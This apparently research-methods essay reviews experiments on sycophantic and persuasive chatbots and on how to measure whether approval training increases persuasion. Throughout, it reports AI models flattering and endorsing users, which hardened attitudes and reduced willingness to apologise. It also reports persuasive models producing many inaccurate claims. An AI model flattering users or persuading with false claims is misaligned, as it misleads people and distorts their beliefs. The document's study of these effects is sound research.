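*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, one had no special instructions, and two were instructed to be sycophantic, one mildly and one strongly. In the opinion study, each of 200 Americans used a single version to discuss stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. They rated their agreement and confidence on five-point scales before and after each discussion, and then rated the chatbot.

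People liked the accuracy-first version least. Their satisfaction was 0.64 points lower than with the default version (95% interval 0.39 to 0.90), and they felt it treated them with less respect. But they changed their opinions about equally often with all four versions. The table gives percentages of discussions.

| Version | Opinion changed | Opinion moved away from neutral | Confidence fell |
|---|---|---|---|
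| Accuracy first | 36.1% | 19.0% | 13.9% |
| Default | 37.7% | 28.3% | 3.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 35.7% | 28.0% | 7.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 38.9% | 26.4% | 9.7% |

The similar figures for changed opinions are weak evidence that the versions were equally influential. If the four groups were about the same size, each version had roughly 150 discussions. Even if these were independent, the 95% interval for a difference between two versions would extend about 11 percentage points either way, and the true difference would have to be about 16 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The real precision was lower because each person contributed three discussions. A five-point scale also misses small changes, since one step corresponds to 25 points on a 0 to 100 scale.

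More importantly, the frequency of change ignores its direction. When Naveed and Fain took direction into account, they found that people who had used the accuracy-first version moved 0.36 points further toward disagreeing with the statements than people who had used the default (interval 0.16 to 0.56). That is about 9 points on a 0 to 100 scale, which is a large effect for a chatbot with no instruction to persuade. So the accuracy-first version, which was the least popular, seems to have influenced opinion differently from the default.

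The kind of influence is harder to determine. If most participants already favoured these proposals, which seems likely, the accuracy-first version may have reduced their enthusiasm, or the default version may have increased it. Separate results for supporters and opponents, and a comparison group that chatted about something neutral, would have helped distinguish these explanations.

Satisfaction and beliefs moved in the same direction in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans about conflicts between people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. After eight rounds, those with the endorsing chatbot judged themselves more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point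 scale, and were less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the chatbot's responses as better and were more willing to use it again. In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a written scenario and read a single reply, and the effect on how right they felt was larger.

Participants in the written scenarios also wrote a message to the other person in the conflict, and these messages showed the same pattern as the ratings. Participants apologised or admitted fault in 75% of messages after reading a disapproving reply, and in 50% after an endorsing one.

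These results look like reinforcement, since people usually think they had good reasons for what they did. However, participants judged how right they had been only after the conversation, and there was no neutral chatbot, so disapproval may have made people doubt themselves more than endorsement reassured them. A neutral chatbot would have been hard to add, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

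Satisfaction just after a conversation may also be a poor guide to the conversation's later effects. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, reports five experiments with 3,075 people, one of which lasted three weeks. Sycophantic AI gave users immediate emotional support but also changed how they approached their closest relationships.

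*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiments closest to political persuasion, with 3,285 participants. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes their design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked with GPT-4o. The control group discussed cats and dogs, while the others discussed gun control with a chatbot that was told to affirm their view, told to challenge it, or given no special instructions. A second experiment covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

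People preferred the agreeing chatbots and saw them as unbiased, but saw the challenging ones as highly biased. The agreeing chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the challenging ones made them less so. This is evidence about r, because an attitude that becomes more extreme has moved further in the direction it already leaned.

In the third experiment, some of the agreeing and challenging chatbots presented facts, while others only validated or disagreed. The one-sided facts accounted for most of the change in how extreme and certain people's views were, while validation accounted for most of the change in enjoyment. If the same holds for approval training, a model that learned to find supporting facts for whatever its users believed would be more of a concern than one that learned only to praise them, which would become popular without hardening their views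 much.

### Feeling persuaded and being persuaded

People's ratings of how persuasive a chatbot was are themselves a kind of approval, so they are a poor substitute for measuring attitudes twice, though they are easier to collect. Naveed and Fain's questionnaire includes a rating of this kind, a question about whether the chatbot's arguments were persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) show how little people's impressions can reveal about what happened in a conversation. They ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, AI systems competed on political issues against ordinary members of the public, the best performers from a persuasion tournament of 1,154 people, elite debaters and professional canvassers. The AI systems beat all four groups, including ordinary people by 8.2 percentage points, the tournament's best by 5.6 and the canvassers by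 5.9.

In the fourth experiment, the AI or a canvasser encouraged people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised donations by 21.3% of the bonus and the canvassers by 6.6%. Participants then rated their partner on seven techniques that might have moved them, such as helping them to plan what to do or making them think about future regret. They gave the AI higher ratings on all seven. Yet the AI had been told to use only one, explaining concretely what a donation achieves, and the biggest differences in ratings were on two of the others. The researchers suggest that people may have given high ratings on all the techniques partly because they generally felt convinced.

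People were also poor judges of accuracy. In the political conversations, participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation with the share of the persuader's claims that were false (r = 0.05). The feeling of having learned a lot was as closely associated with false claims as with true ones.

In these experiments, the AI that people rated more highly was also more persuasive. That will often be true, which makes it attractive to use ratings in place of measured attitude change. But approval training could break the link by teaching a model to sound convincing without changing people's opinions. Researchers should ask how persuasive people found the model after the attitude questions, and treat the answers as another measure of approval. With several models in each arm, they could also check whether the models people call most persuasive change their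 attitudes most.

### Why one model might persuade more than another

If the approval arm does show a gain in persuasion, information is a strong candidate for the cause. The best evidence comes from the second of Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments. Limiting some of the AI systems to the debaters' message length and speed, which meant waiting about 92 seconds before each reply, reduced their persuasive effect by 4.2 percentage points (interval 2.8 to 5.5). The conversations had almost the same number of turns, but the number of checkable claims in each fell from about 37 to 12. People's ratings of the AI, on scales from 0 to 100, also changed.

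| Rating of the AI | Change under the limits |
|---|---|
| Strength of its arguments | −11.8 |
| How much the participant learned | −11.8 |
| How well it understood the participant | −6.8 |
| Enjoyment of the conversation | −6.4 |
| How human it seemed | +7.5 |

Ratings of arguments and learning fell most, which suggests that the limits mainly affected the information people received. But enjoyment fell too. So if raters reward informative answers, approval and persuasion could rise together without either causing the other.

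The experiment imposed the length limit and the delay together, so its results don't show which mattered more. Someone who waits 90 seconds for a reply may lose interest or use the time to think of objections. A transfer experiment could vary length and delay separately, with the same set of conditions in every arm.

A length limit is harder to enforce than it sounds, because models follow instructions about length only loosely. Hackenburg and colleagues solved this by giving each model a new word target every day:

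$$\text{new target} = \frac{E - pM}{1 - p}$$

A model's new target length is (E − pM)/(1 − p), where E is the intended average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the sample already collected. If the goal is 51 words and a model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of the sample, its new target is (51 − 24)/0.6 = 45 words. The final average comes out about right, but early participants may see longer messages than later ones, so researchers should recruit for all arms at the same time.

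#### Claims and their accuracy

The logarithm of the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments. Each additional claim seems to matter less when there are already many. If the limits reduced persuasion only by removing claims, each of the 25 missing claims would have added about 0.17 percentage points. That is less than the 0.30 points per claim in the 2025 study, whose conversations contained fewer than six claims on average.

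Researchers do not agree on an explanation, and Hackenburg and colleagues' data fit several. Each claim may persuade people a little more. More claims may also make a person more likely to hear the one argument that persuades them. Or people may take a large number of arguments as a sign that the position is strong, so the content would hardly matter.

The accuracy of an AI's claims appears to matter less for persuasion than their number. The number of accurate claims explained 75% of the variation in the 2026 data, less than the total number did. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study, 81% of the AI's claims were accurate. But when instructed to rely on facts, the newer version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation and only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Training can also change accuracy and persuasion separately. Training open models to imitate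 persuasive conversations barely affected persuasion but raised their accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, while choosing replies for their effect on beliefs made the models slightly less accurate.

A transfer experiment should therefore count the claims in every arm and check their accuracy. If approval training makes a model more persuasive by adding claims, it matters a great deal whether those claims are true. Language models can do most of the counting and checking. In the 2025 study, professional fact-checkers reviewed 198 messages, and their results correlated with the automated ones at 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy.

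#### Varying warmth and information

Limits on length show whether information could explain a gain, but approval training will probably also make a chatbot warmer. Researchers can separate the effects of information and warmth by varying them independently, as Rathje and colleagues did with facts and agreement. Each trained model would use a warm tone with some participants and a plain tone with others, and in each tone it would give either many facts or only a few. Researchers could produce the four combinations by instructing the model or by having another language model rewrite each reply before the participant sees it.

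The transfer effect in each condition would then point to its source:

| Source of the gain | If every model gives few facts | If every model uses a plain tone |
|---|---|---|
| More information | The gain shrinks | The gain remains |
| A warmer tone | The gain remains | The gain shrinks |
| Information and tone together | The gain shrinks | The gain shrinks |
| Better choice of arguments | Much of the gain remains | The gain remains |

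Tone may matter less than endorsement. In one of Cheng and colleagues' written-scenario experiments, half of the replies were warm and human-like and half were neutral and machine-like. Tone did not significantly affect how right people judged themselves to be, but endorsement had a large effect. But those were single replies about personal conflicts, and tone may matter more over a long political conversation.

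The experiment would measure how much approval training adds under each condition, but not what percentage of the gain is due to information. Suppose the transfer effect is 2 percentage points without restrictions and 0.5 percentage points when every model can give only a few facts. Information was evidently important, but the restriction may also have made the approval-trained model awkward or repetitive.

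#### Why satisfaction scores cannot explain a gain

A simpler approach would be to use the satisfaction scores that participants already give. In a form of mediation analysis, researchers could add satisfaction to a regression that predicts attitude change and see how much the difference between the arms shrinks. But researchers randomly assign the model, not satisfaction. More satisfied participants may have received more informative replies or agreed with the chatbot from the start. They may also be satisfied because the chatbot changed their minds.

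A made-up example shows how wrong the answer can be. Suppose that satisfaction has no effect on attitudes at all. Conversations differ in how informative they are, and one standard deviation more information raises satisfaction by 5 points and moves attitudes by 2 pp. Satisfaction also varies for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Approval training makes conversations half a standard deviation more informative, so it adds 2.5 points of satisfaction and 1 pp of persuasion. Within each arm, the regression then finds that a point of satisfaction goes with

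$$\frac{5 \times 2}{5^2 + 5^2} = 0.2 \text{ pp}$$

of attitude change. Multiplying this by the 2.5 points that training added gives 0.5 pp. The analysis would attribute half of the gain to satisfaction, when the true share is zero. A larger sample would only make the wrong answer more precise.

Analyses of claim counts have a similar weakness. In the 2026 data, the gap between AI and human persuaders almost disappears after adjusting for the number of claims. But Hackenburg and colleagues did not randomly assign that number, and persuaders who make many claims may differ in other ways. Their 2025 analysis is stronger because they randomly assigned the instructions that changed the number of claims. Even so, an instruction to concentrate on facts may also change how a model structures its arguments and how confident it sounds.

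Coaching the debaters might have provided another test. After practising against the AI and studying their earlier conversations, they made about 1.6 (54%) more claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 pp (interval −0.5 to 2.5). At 0.30 pp per claim, the extra claims would have added only about 0.5 pp, so the experiment was too imprecise to show whether those claims helped.

To find out whether satisfaction itself persuades, researchers would have to change how much people like a reply without changing its words. Cheng and colleagues came close to this in an experiment with 801 people. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written them. Those participants trusted the replies more and rated their quality 0.64 points higher on a seven-point scale. The label did not significantly change how right participants thought they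 were or how willing they were to make amends. The experiment could have missed a small effect, and a label can change things other than satisfaction, such as how objective the advice seems. But a transfer experiment could easily include a similar comparison by giving the same model different names or introductions.

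## Measuring beliefs again after a delay

Attitude ratings collected minutes after a pleasant conversation may reflect more than people's beliefs. A good mood may make people readier to agree. They may also want to be polite to a chatbot that was polite to them, or guess that the researchers hope to see a change and report one. Asking again weeks or months later helps to rule out these explanations, because by then the mood has passed and the conversation is no longer fresh. This matters especially for approval training, which should make conversations more pleasant and could therefore inflate immediate ratings more in the approval-trained arm than in the others.

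### Demand effects

A demand effect occurs when participants work out what an experiment is meant to show and answer in a way that confirms it. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, looked for such effects by repeating five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 people. Telling some participants the hypothesis in advance did not make them more likely to confirm it. In one experiment, people considered whether the United States should attack a country that was developing nuclear weapons, and the hypothesis was that they would be less willing if the country was a democracy. Offering workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk 25 cents to confirm this hypothesis increased the effect of democracy by 14 percentage points, but the same offer made no detectable difference in two samples from a survey company.

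Later research mostly agrees, with one important exception. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* found no evidence of these effects among 2,254 people from Prolific, the recruitment site that Hackenburg and colleagues used in 2026. A review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, also concludes that their potential impact is limited. But *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*, which combines 252 results from 52 studies, found that telling people the hypothesis moved their answers toward it by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The effect in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.46 to 0.89 standard deviations, so answers move away from the hypothesis in some settings and considerably toward it in others.

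The null results may be partly because many participants barely read the instructions. *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019), a blog post, discusses this objection. Mummolo and Peterson themselves found that many people could not pick out the hypothesis minutes after reading it. But someone who has just spent 15 minutes debating a policy with a chatbot has a much better idea of what the experiment is about.

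Even a small demand effect could matter when the effect of interest is small. Mummolo and Peterson's most pessimistic estimate is that demand could inflate a typical result by two to three percentage points. That would hardly change the conclusion that a chatbot moves people by 10 pp, but it is more than twice the 1 pp threshold for a gain in ability. Comparing two trained models removes any demand effect that is the same for both, but not the difference that arises if people are more eager to oblige a chatbot they like. If demand added 2 pp in the comparison arm and 3 pp in the approval arm, the experiment would show a false transfer effect of 1 pp.

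Researchers can measure this risk with a method from de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2017), *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, which creates experimenter demand on purpose. In each arm of a transfer experiment, they could tell a few hundred participants that they expect people to move toward the chatbot's position, and tell a few hundred others that they expect the opposite. If the two groups give similar ratings, demand has little influence. If the ratings differ more in the approval arm, the immediate transfer effect is suspect and the delayed measurement becomes more important.

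### How much of the effect remains

Retention is the share of the immediate persuasive effect that is still present at a later measurement:

$$\text{retention}(t) = \frac{P(t)}{P(0)}$$

Here P(0) is the persuasive effect just after the conversation and P(t) is the effect after a delay of t. Researchers should calculate each effect relative to the control group, using only the people who return for the second measurement, because they may have been easier or harder to persuade than those who don't return.

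In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone from their four experiments to a follow-up survey. In the three experiments on political attitudes, 2,782 of 4,055 participants answered, a median of 10 months after their conversations. Among them, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp (−1.1 to 1.9). The table shows these results beside those of other studies.

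| Persuader and outcome | Delay | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, political attitudes, first conversation (2025) | 1 month | 36% |
| GPT-4o, political attitudes, second conversation (2025) | 1 month | 42% |
| Several AI systems, political attitudes (2026) | 10 months (median) | 1.9/12.9, or about 15% |
| Human persuaders, political attitudes (2026) | 10 months (median) | 0.4/7.3, or about 5% |
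| Claude Opus 4.6, donations (2026) | 4.5 months | No detectable effect |
| GPT-4 Turbo, conspiracy beliefs (2024) | 2 months | Close to 100%, as first published |

The 2026 study gives 14% for the AI systems, presumably because it used unrounded numbers. These percentages are very uncertain. Even if the immediate effects were known exactly, the intervals for retention would run from 3% to 26% for AI and from −15% to 26% for humans, so the study cannot show that AI's influence lasts better than humans'. Hackenburg and colleagues also did not preregister the follow-up.

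For donations, participants received a new £1 bonus and again chose how much to give to Save the Children. The AI had originally raised donations by 14.7 percentage points more than the canvassers did. The gap was now 1.4 points, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0, so up to about a third of the original advantage could have remained without being detected.

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered with evidence addressed to their own reasons. Belief fell by about 20% compared with a conversation on another subject. The effect "persisted undiminished for at least 2 months", according to the original article as quoted by Nieman Lab.

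The journal *Science* later published an expression of concern because the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and others had trouble reproducing some of the numbers. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the researchers say the findings hold up in a reanalysis. The corrected data that Costello and colleagues released in September 2026 include 748 people in the first study and 1,346 in the second. Only the first study had follow-ups, at 10 days and two months, so the evidence that the effect lasts comes from the smaller study.

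The contrast with political attitudes may be due to the subject. A person who learns that a piece of evidence for a conspiracy theory is false may never encounter it again, while someone who changes their mind about a tax will keep hearing arguments against their new view. Retention on one kind of belief is therefore a poor guide to retention on another. An average can also hide large differences between issues. For example, retention could average one third because the effect lasts on one issue and vanishes on two others. Researchers should report retention for each issue as well as overall.

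For transfer, the gap between two persuaders matters more than the effect of either. In the 2026 follow-up, the gap between AI and humans shrank from 5.6 pp to 1.5 pp (0.5 to 2.4), so 27% of it remained. At that rate, a transfer effect of 2 pp would shrink to about 0.5 pp after ten months. To still meet the 1 pp threshold then, it would have to start at 3.7 pp, which is more than Hackenburg and colleagues gained on open models by choosing replies for belief change. If 40% of the effect remained after one month, it would have to start at only 2.5 pp to meet the threshold at that point. It therefore seems sensible to use the one-month measurement to judge whether a gain lasts, and longer delays to describe how it fades.

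### Decay as a test

Two models can be equally persuasive at first but differ later. Suppose the comparison models shift people's beliefs by 7.3 percentage points, and 40% of that shift (2.9 points) remains after a month. The table shows what results different effects of approval training might produce.

| Effect of approval training | Transfer effect at once | Transfer effect after a month |
|---|---|---|
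| Adds persuasion that fades at the usual rate | 2.0 pp | 0.8 pp |
| Makes people more agreeable for a few minutes | 2.0 pp | 0 |
| Makes the same influence last longer (50% retention) | 0 | 0.7 pp |
| Makes the same influence fade faster (30% retention) | 0 | −0.7 pp |

An experiment that measured attitudes only once, just after the conversation, could not distinguish the first two rows and would find no transfer in the last two. The first row is the expected result if approval training teaches a model to give more information or better arguments. The second would suggest that people were mostly responding to the chatbot's manner.

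To test the agreement account, researchers should also calculate reinforcement, the movement toward each person's own side, at every follow-up. Reinforcement may last longer than persuasion, since people who leave a conversation more convinced of their own view can often find friends and news sources to support it. No study has yet compared how long the two last.

The shape of the decay is informative too. If political attitudes lost 60% of the effect every month, only about 0.01% would remain after ten months (0.4 to the power of 10). The AI systems' effect was still about 14% of its original size. The one-month and ten-month figures come from different studies with different models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that part of the effect fades quickly and part fades slowly:

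$$P(t) = A\,e^{-t/a} + B\,e^{-t/b}$$

A and B are the sizes of the fast-fading and slow-fading parts, and a and b are the times over which they fade. Politeness and mood would add to A. Estimating all four would take at least four measurements, including the first, and preferably more. With fewer, researchers can still compare the arms at each delay without assuming a curve.

#### Other reasons for fast or slow decay

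A change in belief can be sincere even if it fades quickly. People may change their minds and then forget why, or later hear a better argument from the other side. Attitude change also tends to be less persistent when people evaluate the arguments less thoroughly. Approval training might make replies so easy to accept that readers hardly examine them. The gain would then be real persuasion, but it would still fade quickly.

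Similarly, Hackenburg and colleagues expected the AI systems' effect to fade faster than the human debaters' effect. The AI systems sent long messages almost instantly, which may have left people less opportunity to think of objections than the debaters' short, slow messages did. But the AI's effect retained at least as large a share of its initial size. Because the uncertainty intervals are wide, this is weak evidence against the theory.

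Researchers could test the role of depth of thinking by asking a random half of the participants in every arm to write down the best argument they heard and the best reply to it. If shallow thinking caused the rapid decay, this exercise should slow it. If the extra effect was only politeness, thinking harder should not preserve it. The exercise might also change the immediate effect, so researchers should compare how much of the effect remains with and without the exercise, not just the final ratings.

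Slow decay is easier to interpret. As Hackenburg and colleagues argue, effects that last for months are hard to explain as inattentive answers or attempts to please the researchers. The main alternative explanation is that people remember their earlier rating and repeat it to seem consistent, but few will remember an exact number on a 100-point scale ten months later.

### Running the follow-up

A reasonable schedule would measure beliefs after about 10 days, one month and six months. The first measurement shows how much of the effect fades soon after the conversation, the second can be compared with the 2025 results, and the third shows whether any of the effect lasts. Answering the same question repeatedly may strengthen an attitude, so randomly assigning each participant to one of the three delays would be better than surveying everyone three times. Each delay would then include only part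 of the sample, which the sample size calculation has to allow for.

The follow-up survey should look unrelated to the experiment. It could be a general survey on current affairs that includes the question about the policy participants discussed among twenty others and doesn't mention a chatbot. Participants would still have to agree at the start that the researchers may contact them again. Mummolo and Peterson cite a similar precaution by Druckman and Leeper, who asked a key question only in their final survey so that people would not feel pressure to hold a stable opinion. A transfer experiment could leave out the rating just after the conversation for some participants. If their later attitudes match those of participants who gave the rating, then giving it did not make people stick to their opinions.

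The rating before the conversation could have a similar influence. Many researchers now ask the same question before and after a treatment to make estimates more precise, and they cite work by Clifford, Sheagley and Piston that found little harm in it. But that finding comes from six experiments with convenience samples, as *repeated measure designs in survey experiments* points out, and the participants were relatively experienced at answering surveys.

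The control group remains essential at follow-up. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) is an extreme example of why. Its chatbot had instructions to push people's ratings of an immoral event up if they began below 5 on a nine-point scale, and down if they began above 5. Extreme ratings usually drift toward the middle when measured again, and without a control group that drift would look exactly like lasting persuasion.

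#### Related questions and behaviour

Someone who has changed their mind about a policy should usually answer related questions differently too. If the conversation was about free bus travel for pensioners, the follow-up could repeat the original statement, ask about it in new words, and ask whether the council should spend more on buses. If only people's responses to the original statement changed, that would suggest they remembered a phrase or an answer. Costello and colleagues included tests of this kind and found that the conversations also reduced belief in conspiracy theories that nobody had discussed.

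The follow-up should also give people something to do, such as signing a petition or donating part of a new bonus. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* used several such measures, including an offer to click on the screen up to 100 times to raise money for an organisation. Effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated. Telling the AI to give information about the issue was relatively more effective than other instructions at changing attitudes, but not at changing behaviour. A lasting change in attitude without any change in behaviour would therefore be unsurprising, and wouldn't suggest that the attitude was fake. Behaviour also needs to be measured immediately, because otherwise the share of the effect that remains at follow-up can't be calculated.

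### When people do not come back

Dropout can make a transfer effect appear where none exists, even if the same number of people return in every arm. Suppose each arm has 1,000 people. After a month, 200 in each have moved 10 points toward the target and 800 have not moved, so the average shift is 2 points in both arms and the true transfer effect is zero. In the comparison arm, 70% of the persuaded and 70% of the unpersuaded return. In the approval arm, persuaded people remember the chatbot fondly and 90% of them return, compared with 65% of the others. Each arm then has 700 returning participants, but their average shift is about 2.6 points in the approval arm and 2 points in the comparison arm.

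| | Comparison arm | Approval arm |
|---|---|---|
| Persuaded people who return | 140 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| Other people who return | 560 of 800 | 520 of 800 |
| Total returning | 700 | 700 |
| Average change among them | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The survey would show a lasting transfer effect of about 0.6 percentage points, above the 0.5-point threshold suggested for tendency. Comparing return rates would reveal nothing, because both are 70%. Researchers should still report the rates, since a difference would be a clear warning. They should also compare who returned, especially by how much people's beliefs changed and how satisfied they were in the first survey.

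That information allows reweighting. If only half of the people with a certain combination of characteristics return, each person who returns counts double, and if 80% return, each counts 1.25 times. In the example, weighting by the immediate attitude change would remove the false effect if the people whose attitudes had changed after a month were the same ones whose attitudes had changed at once. It would not help if whether people returned depended on something nobody recorded. Ibrahim and colleagues made a similar assumption in their three-week trial of sycophantic AI, where 15.7% of people in the AI groups did not finish. They used full-information maximum likelihood, which keeps the answers people gave before leaving and assumes that the missing answers depend only on recorded information.

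Bounds require weaker assumptions, but each kind has a drawback. Lee bounds trim the group with fewer dropouts, so they would trim nothing in the example, where the return rates are equal. They also assume that being in one arm rather than the other doesn't make some people more likely to return and others less likely, and the example violates this assumption. Bounds that assume the worst about every missing person are always valid but useless here. With 30% missing in each arm and ratings from 0 to 100, the range of possible differences is 60 points wide.

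A more useful question is how different the missing people would have to be to overturn the result. If a share q returns in each arm and the observed transfer effect is D, the true effect is zero when the transfer effect among the missing people is

$$-\frac{qD}{1-q}$$

With q = 0.7 and D = 0.57, the unrounded figure from the example, this is −1.3 pp. For dropout to explain the result, approval training must have left the missing people 1.3 pp less persuaded than the comparison training did, which is quite possible. If 95% had returned, the figure would be −10.9 pp, and dropout would be an unlikely explanation. Paying people well to return therefore helps more than any later correction.

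### Repeated conversations

Most experiments on AI persuasion use a single conversation, although many people talk to chatbots every day. As *Talk2AI* (2026) points out, research often treats attitude change as a single end-point instead of a process over time. Small effects could add up. If each conversation adds g to the effect, and a share k of the existing effect survives until the next one, then the effect just after conversation n is

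$$g\,\frac{1-k^n}{1-k}$$

With one conversation a month and k = 0.4, a transfer effect of 0.9 pp from one conversation would grow toward 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 pp, passing the 1 pp threshold. But later conversations on the same issue may add less, either because the model has used its best arguments or because the person has lost interest. Only an experiment that randomly assigns people to different numbers of conversations can settle this.

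Ibrahim and colleagues had people discuss personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI 12 times over three weeks. People felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic AI, but their mood after conversations and their certainty about their own views stayed flat or declined slightly. The trial therefore gives no sign that sycophancy made people steadily more certain, at least on personal matters, and it did not measure political attitudes.

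#### Steering as a dose

The longest relevant trial is by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. Its lead author also led PRISM-X. The trial used one model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, at five levels of relationship-seeking, which included humour, claims of personal experience and signs of interest in the user. The researchers learned a steering vector, a pattern that makes this behaviour more likely when they add it to the model's internal activity. If h is the activity at one layer of the network and v is the vector, the steered activity is

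$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

The dose λ took the values −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and negative doses made the model cold and formal. Steering was harder for users to undo than written instructions. When simulated users asked the model to change its style, even strongly steered models moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, while models given only written instructions moved by about 4.

The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to a dose. The participants talked with the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, half of them about emotional matters and half about British policy. The table compares the positive doses with the negative ones on scales from 0 to 100.

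| Outcome | Average difference | Change over four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 | Difference fell from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | Stable |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose at all doses, faster at higher ones |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | Fell at all doses, faster at higher ones |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | Measured only at the start and end |

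Over time, people found the warm model less appealing and the cold one more appealing, yet they became more attached to the warm one. The moderate dose of 0.5 was the most engaging and produced the most attachment. A month of conversations with the warmer models brought no detectable benefit to emotional or social health.

Approval training rewards people's initial reactions. A reward model fitted to first impressions would overestimate how much people will enjoy a warm chatbot after twenty conversations. Feeling understood declined here, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues found that it increased, perhaps because relationship-seeking is different from agreement. In either case, people's reactions to one conversation were a poor predictor of their reactions to the twentieth.

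Kirk and colleagues also collected data on persuasion but kept the results for a separate paper. In the policy conversations, the model always argued in favour, and participants rated their support for the policy before and after. Participants also discussed moral dilemmas and whether to donate part of a £5 bonus. These data could show whether a warmer model persuades more, and whether the difference grows or shrinks over a month. Having the model always argue in favour is a weakness, though. The model became much more sycophantic at higher doses and participants chose their own topics from a list, so agreement could look like persuasion.

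A transfer experiment could borrow the method by learning a vector from pairs of replies with high and low human ratings, and adding it to the starting checkpoint at five strengths. Each participant would talk to the model at one strength throughout, and researchers would randomly assign participants to have one conversation or twenty. Kirk and colleagues ran a separate study with a single conversation and a survey a month later, but they did not randomly assign people between the two studies, so differences in the results may have causes other than the number of conversations. A control group should follow the same schedule with neutral conversations.

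Testing the five strengths would show whether persuasion rises steadily with approval or peaks at a moderate strength, as engagement did. An experiment with only the lowest and highest strengths could miss such a peak. But steering changes the model in one direction, while approval training may change many things at once, including how the model uses facts. A vector from a single fit is also only one version of the treatment, however many strengths researchers test. If a steered model persuades more, that would suggest which part of approval training to examine, but researchers would still need the trained arms to show that the training itself has this effect.

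## Testing people who are hard to persuade

When someone disagrees with the position a chatbot has to defend, the easiest way for the chatbot to please them is to concede. If approval training mainly teaches a model to agree, the trained model should do badly at persuading people who oppose its assigned position, but if it teaches the model to argue convincingly, the model should still persuade them. Testing supporters is less informative, because agreeing with them looks much the same as persuading them.

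An average over all participants can hide a loss of persuasiveness among opponents. Suppose the comparison models move both opponents and supporters 7 pp toward the target stance, while the approval-trained models move opponents 6 pp and supporters 10 pp. With equal numbers on each side, the transfer effect is 1 pp, which reaches the threshold suggested for ability, even though approval training made the models 1 pp worse at persuading opponents. Researchers should report the transfer effect separately for each side, which they can do on every issue if they assign target stances at random.

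| What approval training teaches | Transfer effect among opponents | Among supporters | Among knowledgeable people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing speech | Positive | Positive but smaller, as they have less room to move | Smaller, if the arguments only sound right |
| Accuracy | Positive where the evidence supports the stance | Positive where the evidence supports the stance | At least as large as among others |
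| Agreement | Zero or negative | Positive | Depends on which side they are on |

Researchers can also use the transcripts to count how often each model weakens or abandons its position after the participant objects. These counts would help explain a result, but they can't replace the attitude ratings, because conceding a minor point may make a model more persuasive.

### Kinds of resistance

People resist persuasion for different reasons. Researchers should measure these before the conversation, because the conversation may change them.

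| Kind of resistance | How to measure or create it |
|---|---|
| Opposed to the target stance | Average of several 0 to 100 ratings |
| Certain | A separate rating of how sure they are |
| Knowledgeable | A short quiz on facts about the issue |
| Distrustful of AI | A rating of trust in AI |
| Warned in advance | A warning shown to a random half of participants |
| Unwilling to have the conversation | A choice between the conversation and something else, or the payment they would require |

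Opposition and certainty need separate questions because someone can give a rating of 10 without having thought much about the issue. On knowledge, the political scientist John Zaller argued that moderately aware people are the easiest to persuade, as de Benedictis-Kessner, Berinsky and colleagues explain in *Persuading the Enemy* (2019). They pay enough attention to come across political messages, but not enough to argue against them effectively. In a chatbot experiment everyone receives the message, so on this theory resistance should rise with knowledge.

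Within any of these groups, the transfer effect still comes from a randomised comparison, but differences between groups are harder to interpret. If approval training helps less with people who distrust AI, the reason could be their distrust, age, politics or education. A warning avoids this problem because researchers assign it at random.

It is also easy to test too many groups. Hackenburg and colleagues examined 14 characteristics in their 2026 experiments. After correcting for the number of tests, they found that only two clearly affected the AI systems' advantage over human persuaders. A transfer experiment should name a few groups in advance, starting with opponents.

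### How far opponents move

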